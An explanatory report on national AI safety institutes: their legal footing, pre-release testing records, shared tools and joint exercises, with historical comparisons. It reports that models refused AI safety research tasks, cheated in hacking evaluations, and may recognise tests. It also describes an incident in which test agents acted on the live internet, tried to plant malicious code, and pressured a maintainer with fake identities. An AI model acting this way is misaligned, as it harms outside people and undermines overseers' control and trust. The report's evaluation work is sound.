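A statute is valuable mainly as protection, and the American case shows how much that protection depends on the wording. A law that only established the centre would have made it harder to close and might have prevented the autumn change of name. It would have kept Burns in the job only if it also limited the president's power to remove the director, and kept the reports public only if it included a duty to publish. The president could still have given the classified work to the NSA. Even a clause fixing the centre inside NIST would do little to stop its officials reporting informally to the White House,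 so independence would need separate provisions.

Both institutes have also survived a change of ruling party without a statute, so lacking one leads to closure less often than critics imply. But the American centre lost some control over its leadership and publications, and that kind of uncertainty makes it harder to recruit people who could earn more elsewhere.

The power to compel access matters most when a developer stops cooperating or its government tells it to stop. When the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute, a British right of access would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse the request. Britain would have struggled to enforce that right against American companies holding unreleased models in the United States, and its main threat would have been to keep those models off the British market. The EU can make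 the same threat, and its market is much larger.

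## Which institutes have tested frontier models before release?

Only the British and American institutes have a public record of testing frontier models before release, and the British record is fuller and more recent. There is no firm evidence that any other body on the list has independently tested a named frontier model, although Australia's government says its institute has begun such work.

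The public evidence for an institute's testing can reach five levels:

1. No published test.
2. A part in a joint exercise, in which several institutes run an agreed set of tests.
3. The institute's own test of a model after its release.
4. The institute's own test of a model before its release.
5. A finding from before release that the developer says it acted on.

An institute needs some staff for a joint exercise, its own tools and compute for a test after release, and a developer's cooperation for a test before release. The top level also requires the developer to fix something and then publicly credit the institute, and companies seldom do both. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and other outside evaluators. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant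 risk, 154 (86 per cent) had no specific, publicly documented response from the company. This measure counts a company that quietly fixes a flaw as unresponsive, so the true response rate is probably higher.

The table places each body at the highest level that public evidence supports.

| Institute | Highest level | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Own test before release | Tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 |
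| US | Own test before release | Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 with the British institute, December 2024 |
| Australia | Joint exercise | The institute's own list of Network exercises |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, EU AI Office, France, Kenya | Joint exercise at most | The Network's exercise on AI agents, July 2025 |
| Germany, India | No published test | None known |

Britain's AI Security Institute says it had begun testing models before release by February 2024. Late that year, it and its American counterpart published two joint evaluations, of o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These count as each institute's own tests because both had access to an unreleased model and did the work themselves. No later American report on a named, unreleased model is firmly established, though the American institute said in May 2026 that it had evaluated some unreleased models.

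"Before release" can be ambiguous for open-weight models. The two institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July 2026. Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier but planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The test therefore came after the launch but before the planned release of the weights, which a company can't recall once people have downloaded them, although it can still withdraw a service. Neither institute could have forced Moonshot to wait.

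### Two British evaluations

The tests on Claude Opus 4.5 looked for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user intended, such as secretly sabotaging AI safety research while working as a research assistant. According to a summary by Nexairi Mentis, the institute found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. But the preview version of Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4.5 often refused safety-related tasks, giving reasons such as the direction of the research or the involvement of their own training.

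A test like this shows little if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. The institute found that the models couldn't reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use, and that Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. This makes the result more credible, though a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

The second evaluation measured hacking ability on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent tries to take over. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, the range was a company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had put it through a security review and planted no way in, so a model had to find its own.

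OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol, included for comparison, failed every time. Twelve runs is a small number, but a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all of them.

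Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It gives three reasons not to treat the result as a forecast of real attacks: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. If the error affected all three models equally, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol still stands.

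The finding was useful outside OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. The publication date doesn't show whether the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, because OpenAI already had a public version by then.

An older British cyber range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, about 20 machines and a deliberate route in. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, a simulated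 industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had completed that range.

By December the newest models were beating a harder range every time. Evaluators have to keep building new tests, because a range that every strong model completes no longer shows which is better. They also have to read the transcripts, since the institute found in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut can score higher than its hacking ability warrants.

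### What the American centre has published

The most detailed recent American evaluations cover Chinese open-weight models after their release. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check its setup. The comparison includes scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had evaluated in April.

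| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Best American model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | — | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3% | About 32% (estimate) | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 80.1% (Mythos Preview) |
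| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 95.5% (GPT-5.5) |

The two Chinese models scored close to each other on software and science. They trailed the best American models by only a few points on science questions but by more than 35 points on rewriting programs. An institute that relied on question-and-answer tests, which are much cheaper to run, would have concluded that the gap had almost closed.

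The centre judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. This agrees with the AI Security Institute's estimate that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models. The agreement makes both estimates more believable, though the two institutes share some methods and had worked together before.

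GLM-5.2's safeguards were inconsistent. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused during ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Anyone running an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, so the centre treated its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

In their joint report on Kimi K3, CAISI (2026) and the British institute found the model better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, against 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own report the week before. The earlier report put the standard error at 0.9 points, so random variation is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The discrepancy doesn't affect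 the joint report's main conclusion, but it is a reason to treat differences of two or three points between separate reports with caution.

The GLM-5.2 report also contains good evidence of the centre's access to American models. The centre's evaluators tested versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that lacked some of the public versions' safeguards. The developers must have arranged that access. The centre published the scores in July, after the June order to stop publishing its reviews, so the public still saw some results for American models, as comparisons for a Chinese one.

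The centre has reportedly carried out more than 40 evaluations, many of them unpublished. NIST's list of the centre's work includes fewer than ten published model assessments. It is unclear how many of the others took place before release, or whether several tests of one model count as one evaluation. The total is strong evidence that the centre tests many models, though readers can learn little from it about the results.

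### What the system cards show

When developers release a model, they report its tests and risks in a system card. A card that credits a government institute with a finding is good evidence that the institute tested the model, because the developer has little reason to invent the institute's involvement. Kahn (2026) writes in *A troubling rogue AI incident* that frontier developers frequently publish the British institute's findings in their system cards.

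Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Kahn's account supports the finding about the British institute, but Transformer is the only source for the one about the American centre, and two documents are a small sample. Transformer doesn't say what the vulnerabilities were or whether the developers fixed them, so the comparison isn't quite enough to put the British institute at the top of the scale.

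The table brings together what is known about government testing of major releases by OpenAI and Anthropic, from system cards and from other documents.

| Model | Known government testers | Before release? | What they found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK | Yes | No confirmed sabotage; frequent refusals of safety-related tasks | AI Security Institute for timing; Nexairi Mentis for findings |
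| Claude Mythos Preview | UK, US | Not established | Large improvement on simulated attacks | AI Security Institute; CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | UK, US | Not established | Second model to complete one of the British simulated attacks | AI Security Institute; CAISI |
| Claude Mythos and Fable | UK; US test reported | Probably, for the UK | Multiple vulnerabilities, all credited to the UK | Transformer |
| GPT-5.6 | UK | Probably | Multiple vulnerabilities | Transformer |
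| GPT-6 Astra | UK | Not established | Succeeded on Zero Energy in every completed run | EconoTimes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK | Not established | Succeeded on Zero Energy in every run | EconoTimes |

Transformer's comparison does not include Google. Google DeepMind has agreements with both institutes, and its American agreement provides for evaluation before release, so government tests of its Gemini models are likely. But the agreements do not prove that any tests took place, and no government finding about a particular Gemini model is firmly established.

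Anthropic did not give the British institute access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. This was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which suggests that it had routinely taken part until then. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that Anthropic had initially limited the model to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

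Kelly reports that the White House's request to test new models first also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. If a system card from the weeks before the administration dropped that request doesn't mention the British institute, the omission isn't evidence of how skilled the institute is.

If a system card doesn't mention an institute, that is usually weak evidence that the institute didn't test the model, because some tests are kept secret. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an institute tested a certain model, and that developers credit half of all such tests in their system cards. If the card doesn't mention the institute, the outsider's estimate should fall only to 67 per cent. If developers credit just one test in ten, it should fall to 78 per cent.

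The United States has probably moved towards the second case since June 2026. Officials have restricted the centre's reports, and its newer agreements allow classified tests. The restriction applies only to what the centre publishes, but a company that wants good relations with the White House might also leave the tests out of its card. Some American tests also happen too late to be included in a card. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the company took it offline, when the card was probably already public.

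In its account of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), OpenAI cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" but does not name the external testers. A count of named institutes would miss any government body among them.

### Is Australia testing the most powerful models?

Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, said in a July 2026 speech (*AI Safety Forum*) that the country's AI Safety Institute was already "testing the most powerful models on the planet". He said the institute had started testing in its first month of operations and was working with "technical partners". He did not name a model, a developer or a testing partner, or say whether the tests took place before or after release.

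He did describe two projects. In one, the institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, are developing a framework for the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. In the other, the national science agency CSIRO is studying how people can oversee capable AI systems, with support from the Australian and British institutes. Both are relevant, but neither tests a particular frontier model.

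The claim that Australia's institute has tested a frontier model could still be true. Charlton said its team includes people who have worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind, and in May it signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts. Such people could run existing tests on a public model within a month using an ordinary customer account, and that would count as testing a frontier model. Testing an unreleased model would require more than Australia's memorandum with Anthropic promises. A short report naming the model, the date and the partner would move Australia up the scale.

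Japan's institute has made no comparable, well-documented claim, and the Japanese government said in April 2026 that the institute lacked the resources to carry out evaluations. The one-off grant may change this, and a first named test would be a good sign that the grant is funding more than guidance documents.

South Korea has a somewhat stronger basis for testing, because its science ministry's agreement with Anthropic lists evaluating models and agents as a shared task. No result from that work is firmly established. For Singapore and Canada, neither a named test nor an agreement with a developer is firmly established, so there is little evidence to challenge their place in the table.

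The EU AI Office can demand a model for evaluation but is not known to have done so. Companies' answers to its information requests can't replace an independent test. The Office may be testing released models privately to prepare for enforcement, but this work would be evidence of capacity only once it became public or led to a decision.

### When a British test reached real people

The AI Security Institute has the best testing record of the institutes, but its *Incident Report* describes a serious accident. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. An AI agent that was supposed to be solving a hacking challenge had been acting against real people on the live internet.

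The evaluators were comparing two cyber ranges. They ran seven models 122 times in total, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, then created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the agents' actions from succeeding.

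Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), compared with 1 of 35 (3 per cent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. The 21 per cent may therefore overstate how often the behaviour would start on its own.

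No agent broke out of the test environment. The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common practice and helped measure a model's full ability. The evaluators had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

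*Incident Report* also blames the lack of live monitoring. The agents' unauthorised actions began on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days, until a general security alert exposed them. Institute staff then stopped every run within an hour.

The institute had also had a warning. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that some online critics thought the danger of giving such models open internet access was obvious after this disclosure. The institute conceded that it had once judged the risk acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

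People disagree about how much to blame the models. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also held the institute responsible, though he praised its candour. Both are right about who was responsible for the test, but nobody asked the agents to deceive a volunteer programmer, so the incident also revealed behaviour that developers needed to know about.

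Kahn argued in *Fortune* that the institute deserves far more scrutiny, because developers trust it with unreleased models, other governments copy it, and its move to the Cabinet Office is likely to make its director more influential. He asked whether the institute is reducing the risks of AI or "posing new dangers of its own". That is a fair question about any body that runs dangerous models with their safeguards off, and it becomes more pressing as the models improve.

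The institute is not known to have answered Kahn directly. Its main response to criticism is *Incident Report*, published about three weeks before his article. In it, the institute called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task is solvable as intended. It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but the two had not yet settled the scope.

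The institute soon scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, iTnews reported, and on 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. It also based a new test on the accident and found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

A smaller institute could copy the British tests much more easily than the precautions around them. The British institute had a security team that spotted the traffic, engineers who could shut everything down within an hour, and experts who reviewed all 122 runs with the help of automated scanning. An institute with only a few staff that ran the same range with the same settings might not have noticed the agent.

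## How much capacity can a small institute borrow?

A small institute can get most of its testing software and many of its test questions from other institutes for free. It can rarely borrow access to an unreleased model, and it needs its own staff who can tell whether a test has worked. Borrowed capacity is what an institute can do only with other institutes' tools, staff, results or access, which it gets through shared software, joint tests, and exchanges of people and findings.

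### Shared software

The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an open-source program for testing AI models. According to its guide, each test combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the tasks, usually with the right answers or grading instructions. The solver gets a response from the model, either with a single prompt or by running it as an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades the response by comparing text or by using another model to judge it. Another institute can therefore replace an English dataset with a Korean one and keep most of the rest.

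Inspect saves a new institute a lot of engineering. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists Inspect's built-in agents and its sandboxing system, which keeps code written by a model away from the tester's other machines. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests, according to the AI Security Institute. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, gave up its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves". An institute still has to decide whether an agent in the sandbox may use the internet, the choice that led to the British accident in July 2026.

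The British institute reports that other government institutions have adopted its program, Inspect, but it has an interest in saying so, and download counts would not show whether governments use it. Joint tests provide better evidence. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes hacking tests that Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran in 2025 with code that used Inspect as a common format. The European Commission (2025) confirmed in a notice that the AI Office ran its share.

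Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, also has users beyond its own institute. Singapore ran two multi-country exercises on it and put the datasets from one online. In September 2025, Japan released a third tool, which turns the country's written guides into test questions for companies. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) reports that about ten companies gave feedback on the tool. There is no firm evidence that another government uses it, but Japan built it mainly for businesses.

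### The joint tests

The Network's members have run three rounds of joint tests, the last of which had two strands.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Languages | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one benchmark, English in two | Three public benchmarks; no item counts published |
| Multilingual test, first results February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | 699 prompts, fewer in some languages |
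| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | The same nine | Two unnamed models | 9 | 156 tasks per language |
| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | UK, EU and Australia ran it; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with analysis | Two unnamed open-weight models | — | 119 tasks, ten attempts each |

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. Singapore first got 89.9 per cent, while Britain and the United States got about 95 and 96. The teams compared code and transcripts and found that their programs extracted answers differently and allowed responses of different lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). On a reading test, where the teams deliberately wrote different prompts, the scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. The Network acknowledged that both tests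 were probably too easy for current models, but it wanted to compare methods. Its other members mostly contributed advice and discussed the results.

The second round gave more countries practical work. It tested two models' safeguards in ten languages against requests involving crime, privacy and copyright, and against attempts to override the models' instructions. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the grading guide, while the others translated prompts or corrected machine translations, then graded the responses. Australia and Japan also ran the tests in one language each. Australia had no institute yet, so it drew on researchers at CSIRO's Data61, according to the Australian Department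 of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. A judge model's grades differed from the human grades on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses. Some problems needed local knowledge to spot. For example, Canadian graders noticed that a prompt about infringing T. S. Eliot's copyright made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

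The third round tested agents that could use simulated tools such as email and banking. In the fraud and data-leak strand, one model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 per cent. Members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. They had to keep the translations consistent, because a tool could fail if a name was translated in the task but not in the tool.

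The hacking strand produced practical advice for testers. Letting a model process 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each attempt, instead of 2.5 million, brought almost no extra successes. On one benchmark, a keyword search found signs of a fault in the virtual machine, such as a missing file, in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores.

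There is no firm evidence of a new joint test in 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has concentrated on written guidance instead, releasing a consensus document in February and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) in July. The July guidance covers only existing, automatically graded tests. It leaves out building new tests, testing agents or safeguards, and interpreting results, which are harder for a new institute to learn. AISI says the members plan to give particular attention to agents next.

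### What the smaller members contributed

The third round is the best guide to what each member can do, because Seah and colleagues describe the division of work in detail.

| Member | Known part in the third round |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the fraud and data-leak strand, ran its main tests and graded Hindi |
| UK | Led the hacking strand, ran tests and supplied a statistical method |
| Australia | Ran hacking tests, checked Singapore's English grades and proposed extra measures |
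| EU AI Office | Ran hacking tests |
| France | Contributed an existing set of tasks, graded French, and ran the test on another model with a rewritten prompt for the judge |
| South Korea | Graded Korean, ran tests on six more models and helped analyse the hacking results |
| Japan | Graded Japanese and checked Singapore's English grades |
| Canada | Graded Farsi and helped analyse the hacking results |
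| Kenya | Wrote ten fraud tasks with their tools, graded Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking results |

All nine did more than sign. Kenya's team wrote ten tasks, the only ones created for the fraud and data-leak strand, even though there is no good evidence that Kenya has an institute. Most of the other tasks came from public benchmarks. Writing ten tasks is a small job compared with designing a whole test, and Singapore ran them. France and South Korea showed more independence because they changed the test and ran it themselves.

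### People, computing and findings

Canada has the best-documented arrangement for borrowing from another institute. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence safety* promised secondments and shared computing. It also said the British institute would share its priority time on public supercomputers for joint research. There is no firm evidence of how many people have moved or how much computing Canada has used.

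In July 2025, Canada's institute signed a $1 million partnership with its British counterpart to fund AI alignment research, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The money, about a tenth of the Canadian institute's average yearly budget, pays for a share in a research programme rather than a team of testers. According to the same note, Canada also has a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, but its terms are unclear.

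Institutes can share software more easily than findings. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed that the two institutes by default share testing software, standards and lessons about running an institute. By default, they would withhold early access to models, as well as pre-release results until the model was public. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, and pre-release results once the model was public. A leak could help a competitor or an attacker, and developers might stop cooperating with an institute that passed on their secrets.

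The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests that evaluators could securely send details of successful jailbreaks to trusted bodies such as Network members. This would help small institutes only if the institutes that hold the details agreed to share them. The Logic reported that Britain and the United States had a deal to share information and develop tests together, and the two have since published joint evaluations. The closest known exchange of results is therefore between two institutes that already have good access to models.

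### An institute with ten technical staff

Suppose an institute with ten technical staff wants to test a newly released model as an agent in a language no partner has covered. It could base its test on the fraud and data-leak exercise.

| Step | What it can borrow | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Set the question | The Network's guidance on objectives | A ministry or regulator that will use the answer |
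| Get the model | Usually nothing | A paid account, or downloaded weights and computers to run them |
| Choose the tasks | English tasks and simulated tools | A check against local law and custom, and some new tasks |
| Translate | Translation rules from earlier exercises | Native speakers who can correct tasks and code together |
| Run the test | Inspect or Moonshot, and perhaps a partner's help | An engineer to connect the model and read the logs |
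| Grade the output | A grading guide and a prompt for a judge model | Native speakers to grade responses |
| Interpret and report | Statistical methods and a report template | Someone who can explain the result and answer for it |

The work is manageable for a team of this size. If translating and checking takes 25 minutes for each of 156 tasks and 30 minutes for each of 132 tools, it would take 131 hours in total. If two people each spend ten minutes grading every response in three runs, grading would take another 156 hours. Together that is about seven working weeks for one person, or under three weeks for three people, plus time for engineering. Testing the next model would require only grading, because the institute could reuse its translations.

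A judge model could save much of the grading time, but the saving depends on the language. The two judge models disagreed with human graders 10 and 14 per cent of the time in the French fraud tasks, and about 38 and 42 per cent of the time across all the Kiswahili tasks. So an institute can rely least on judge models when it works in a language with little training data, where its contribution would be most distinctive.

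The result would also be imprecise. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The test could detect a large gap between two languages, but to detect a small one the institute would need to translate more tasks.

### Does relying on partners make sense?

Specialisation is a good reason to rely on partners. Working alone, Singapore would have had to hire Farsi speakers and Canada would have had to build the test that Singapore ran. Thurnherr argues that sharing methods and tools helps more institutes contribute and avoids needless duplication, but she warns against a research "monoculture" in which everyone depends on the same approach.

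Institutes can save money by sharing the work of building a test, but the pilot suggests that some of them should still run it separately. Singapore's program marked the model more than six points too low on maths, and the error came to light because two other institutes had run the same test. If those two had borrowed Singapore's score instead, all three institutes would have had the wrong number.

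The case for borrowing is weakest on early access to models. Every model the Network named in its joint tests was already public, and the tests were meant more to improve methods than to judge the models. A small member can learn a lot about testing from them without getting any warning about the next frontier model. A partner's published report may give that warning, but the partner decides when to publish and what to leave out.

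A borrowed test can also mislead an institute that can't check it. On tasks involving sensitive information, one agent's pass rate was eight points higher in Farsi than in English, which made it look safer in Farsi. The Canadian graders read the transcripts and found that the agents often started harmful tasks in Farsi but failed to operate the tools. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. An institute that had received only the scores could have told its government that the agent was safer in Farsi.

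### What happened when the United States did less

Partners may also withdraw, and American participation since 2024 is a partial test of how much that matters. The United States took the initiative in launching the Network, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute list it among four countries leading the joint tests in November 2024, but the published reports on the two 2025 rounds do not list it as a participant.

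The reason for the American absence is unclear. The change of government may not explain the absence from the first multilingual round, since the results came out about three weeks after President Trump took office. A lack of staff does not obviously explain the longer absence either, since Japan's institute put the American centre's staff at about 60 in March 2026, twice the 2024 figure.

The other members carried on, and the third round was their largest exercise so far. They used an American version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, because the American centre had put the code online. The United States also stayed in the Network. Its centre hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and the Network's July 2026 guidance builds on a draft from NIST. Institutes that lend capacity also have their own aims. In February 2026, for example, NIST said the American centre would continue to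 "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

The partners lost American labour in the joint tests but kept the published code. Access to new models and to the centre's findings was less dependable. In 2026 the administration restricted the centre's reports and briefly asked two developers to withhold new models from Britain. The worry about withdrawal is therefore justified for access and findings, but much less so for open-source software.

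A British withdrawal would probably do more damage, because no other member has a comparable testing staff to take over. Inspect's open licence, described by Interoperable Europe, would let other institutes keep using and changing the program. But someone would have to maintain it, and tests soon become too easy for new models. A London nonprofit already maintains the companion collection of tests outside government. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* says that the collection now accepts code changes only from approved contributors, though others can report faults and list their own tests. A small institute therefore has limited influence over it.

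### What borrowing can replace

Borrowing can save a small institute months of engineering and much of the cost of writing test questions. It could also provide some computing, if partners keep promises like Britain's to Canada. A budget of a few million dollars is therefore more useful than it looks beside Britain's. However, a partner can't provide the legal power to demand a model from a developer, and it will rarely be free to share its own early access to models.

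A partner also cannot fully replace technical staff. In the example, the institute needs at least an engineer who can find a fault in a test and native speakers who can judge the responses. It could start with three or four such people and borrow most of the rest. Without any, it could pass on another institute's results but could not tell whether they held in its own language.

A practical check is whether an institute could rerun its part of a joint test if its partner left. Among the smaller testers, France, South Korea, Australia and the EU AI Office have the strongest evidence that they could, because each ran part of the 2025 agent exercise. Japan ran part of the multilingual test. Canada and Kenya have shown that they can translate, grade and analyse, but there is no firm evidence yet that either has run a test of its own.

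## What happened when other state agencies spread faster than their capacity?

Governments copied agencies from one another long before AI safety institutes existed, and the new agencies often lacked the means to do their work, though the size of the shortfall varied widely. About two-thirds of the national human rights institutions that their global alliance had reviewed by late 2022 fully met the international standard. The median competition agency's budget in 2010 was about 1 per cent of the American equivalent.

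### Science agencies in countries with few scientists

After the Second World War, governments across the world founded agencies to plan and coordinate scientific research. *International organizations as teachers of norms* (Finnemore, 1993) tested two explanations for this. The usual one is that governments create such agencies when they need them, for example because the country now has many scientists or a military rival. The other is that an international organisation had taught governments to want them.

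If need was the cause, governments should have founded their agencies at similar levels of scientific activity, wealth or military spending, whenever they reached them. If teaching was the cause, very different countries should have founded them at about the same time. Finnemore measured need with indicators that included the number of scientists in research jobs, research spending, income per head and defence spending, and found no correlation with the pattern of adoption. When Congo founded its research council in 1963, it had little need for a national body to coordinate its scientists, since it reported only nine in research jobs and spent 0.11 per cent of its GDP on research. Cameroon had eighty scientists when it founded its agency two years later.

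UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, taught governments to set up science policy agencies. It surveyed national research councils in the early 1950s, held regional conferences on science policy and sent advisers to governments that had no such agency. It completed or began missions to found agencies in 15 countries, 11 of them in Africa, including Kenya, which now has a seat in the Network. Almost all the founding laws that governments drafted themselves cite a UNESCO conference as a reason for acting.

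UNESCO was closely involved in planning Lebanon's science council. In 1961 one of its officials, Yvan de Hemptinne, proposed an elaborate three-tier structure, which his superiors made him simplify. A Lebanese commission then wrote a bill, de Hemptinne wrote another that guaranteed the council at least 1 per cent of the state budget, and UNESCO combined the two. UNESCO's director-general wrote that the project had "great value as an example". In 1964 the organisation sent Lebanon a consultant who was deputy director of the British government's research department, one of the oldest such bodies.

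The correlations alone don't show that UNESCO's influence led countries to create the councils. Many of the 15 countries were newly independent and were founding all sorts of agencies in the same few years, and a government with nine scientists might have wanted a council because it wanted more scientists. The letters and draft laws are better evidence of UNESCO's influence, but Finnemore found them in UNESCO's own archive in Paris, and she acknowledges that this could make the organisation look more important than it was. National archives might show more local demand.

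### Human rights institutions and their entrance test

A national human rights institution is a state body, such as a commission or an ombudsman, meant to protect rights independently of the government. The UN promoted the model through the Paris Principles, standards that its General Assembly endorsed in 1993. These include a legal mandate, independence and adequate funding. The institutions' global alliance, GANHRI, reviews each applicant and gives an A for full compliance or a B for partial compliance.

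By November 2022 the alliance had reviewed 130 institutions, according to SDG16 Now, which tracks progress on the UN's development goal for justice and institutions. Of these, 89 had an A, 31 had a B, and 10 had a lower grade or none. So 41, or 32 per cent, fell short of the standard. The true share is probably larger, because the figures leave out institutions the alliance has not reviewed.

The gap did not widen as the model spread. In 2015, 73 institutions had an A grade and 28 had a B, so A grades made up 72 per cent of the combined total. By 2022 that share was 74 per cent. GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 institutions with an A as of November 2024.

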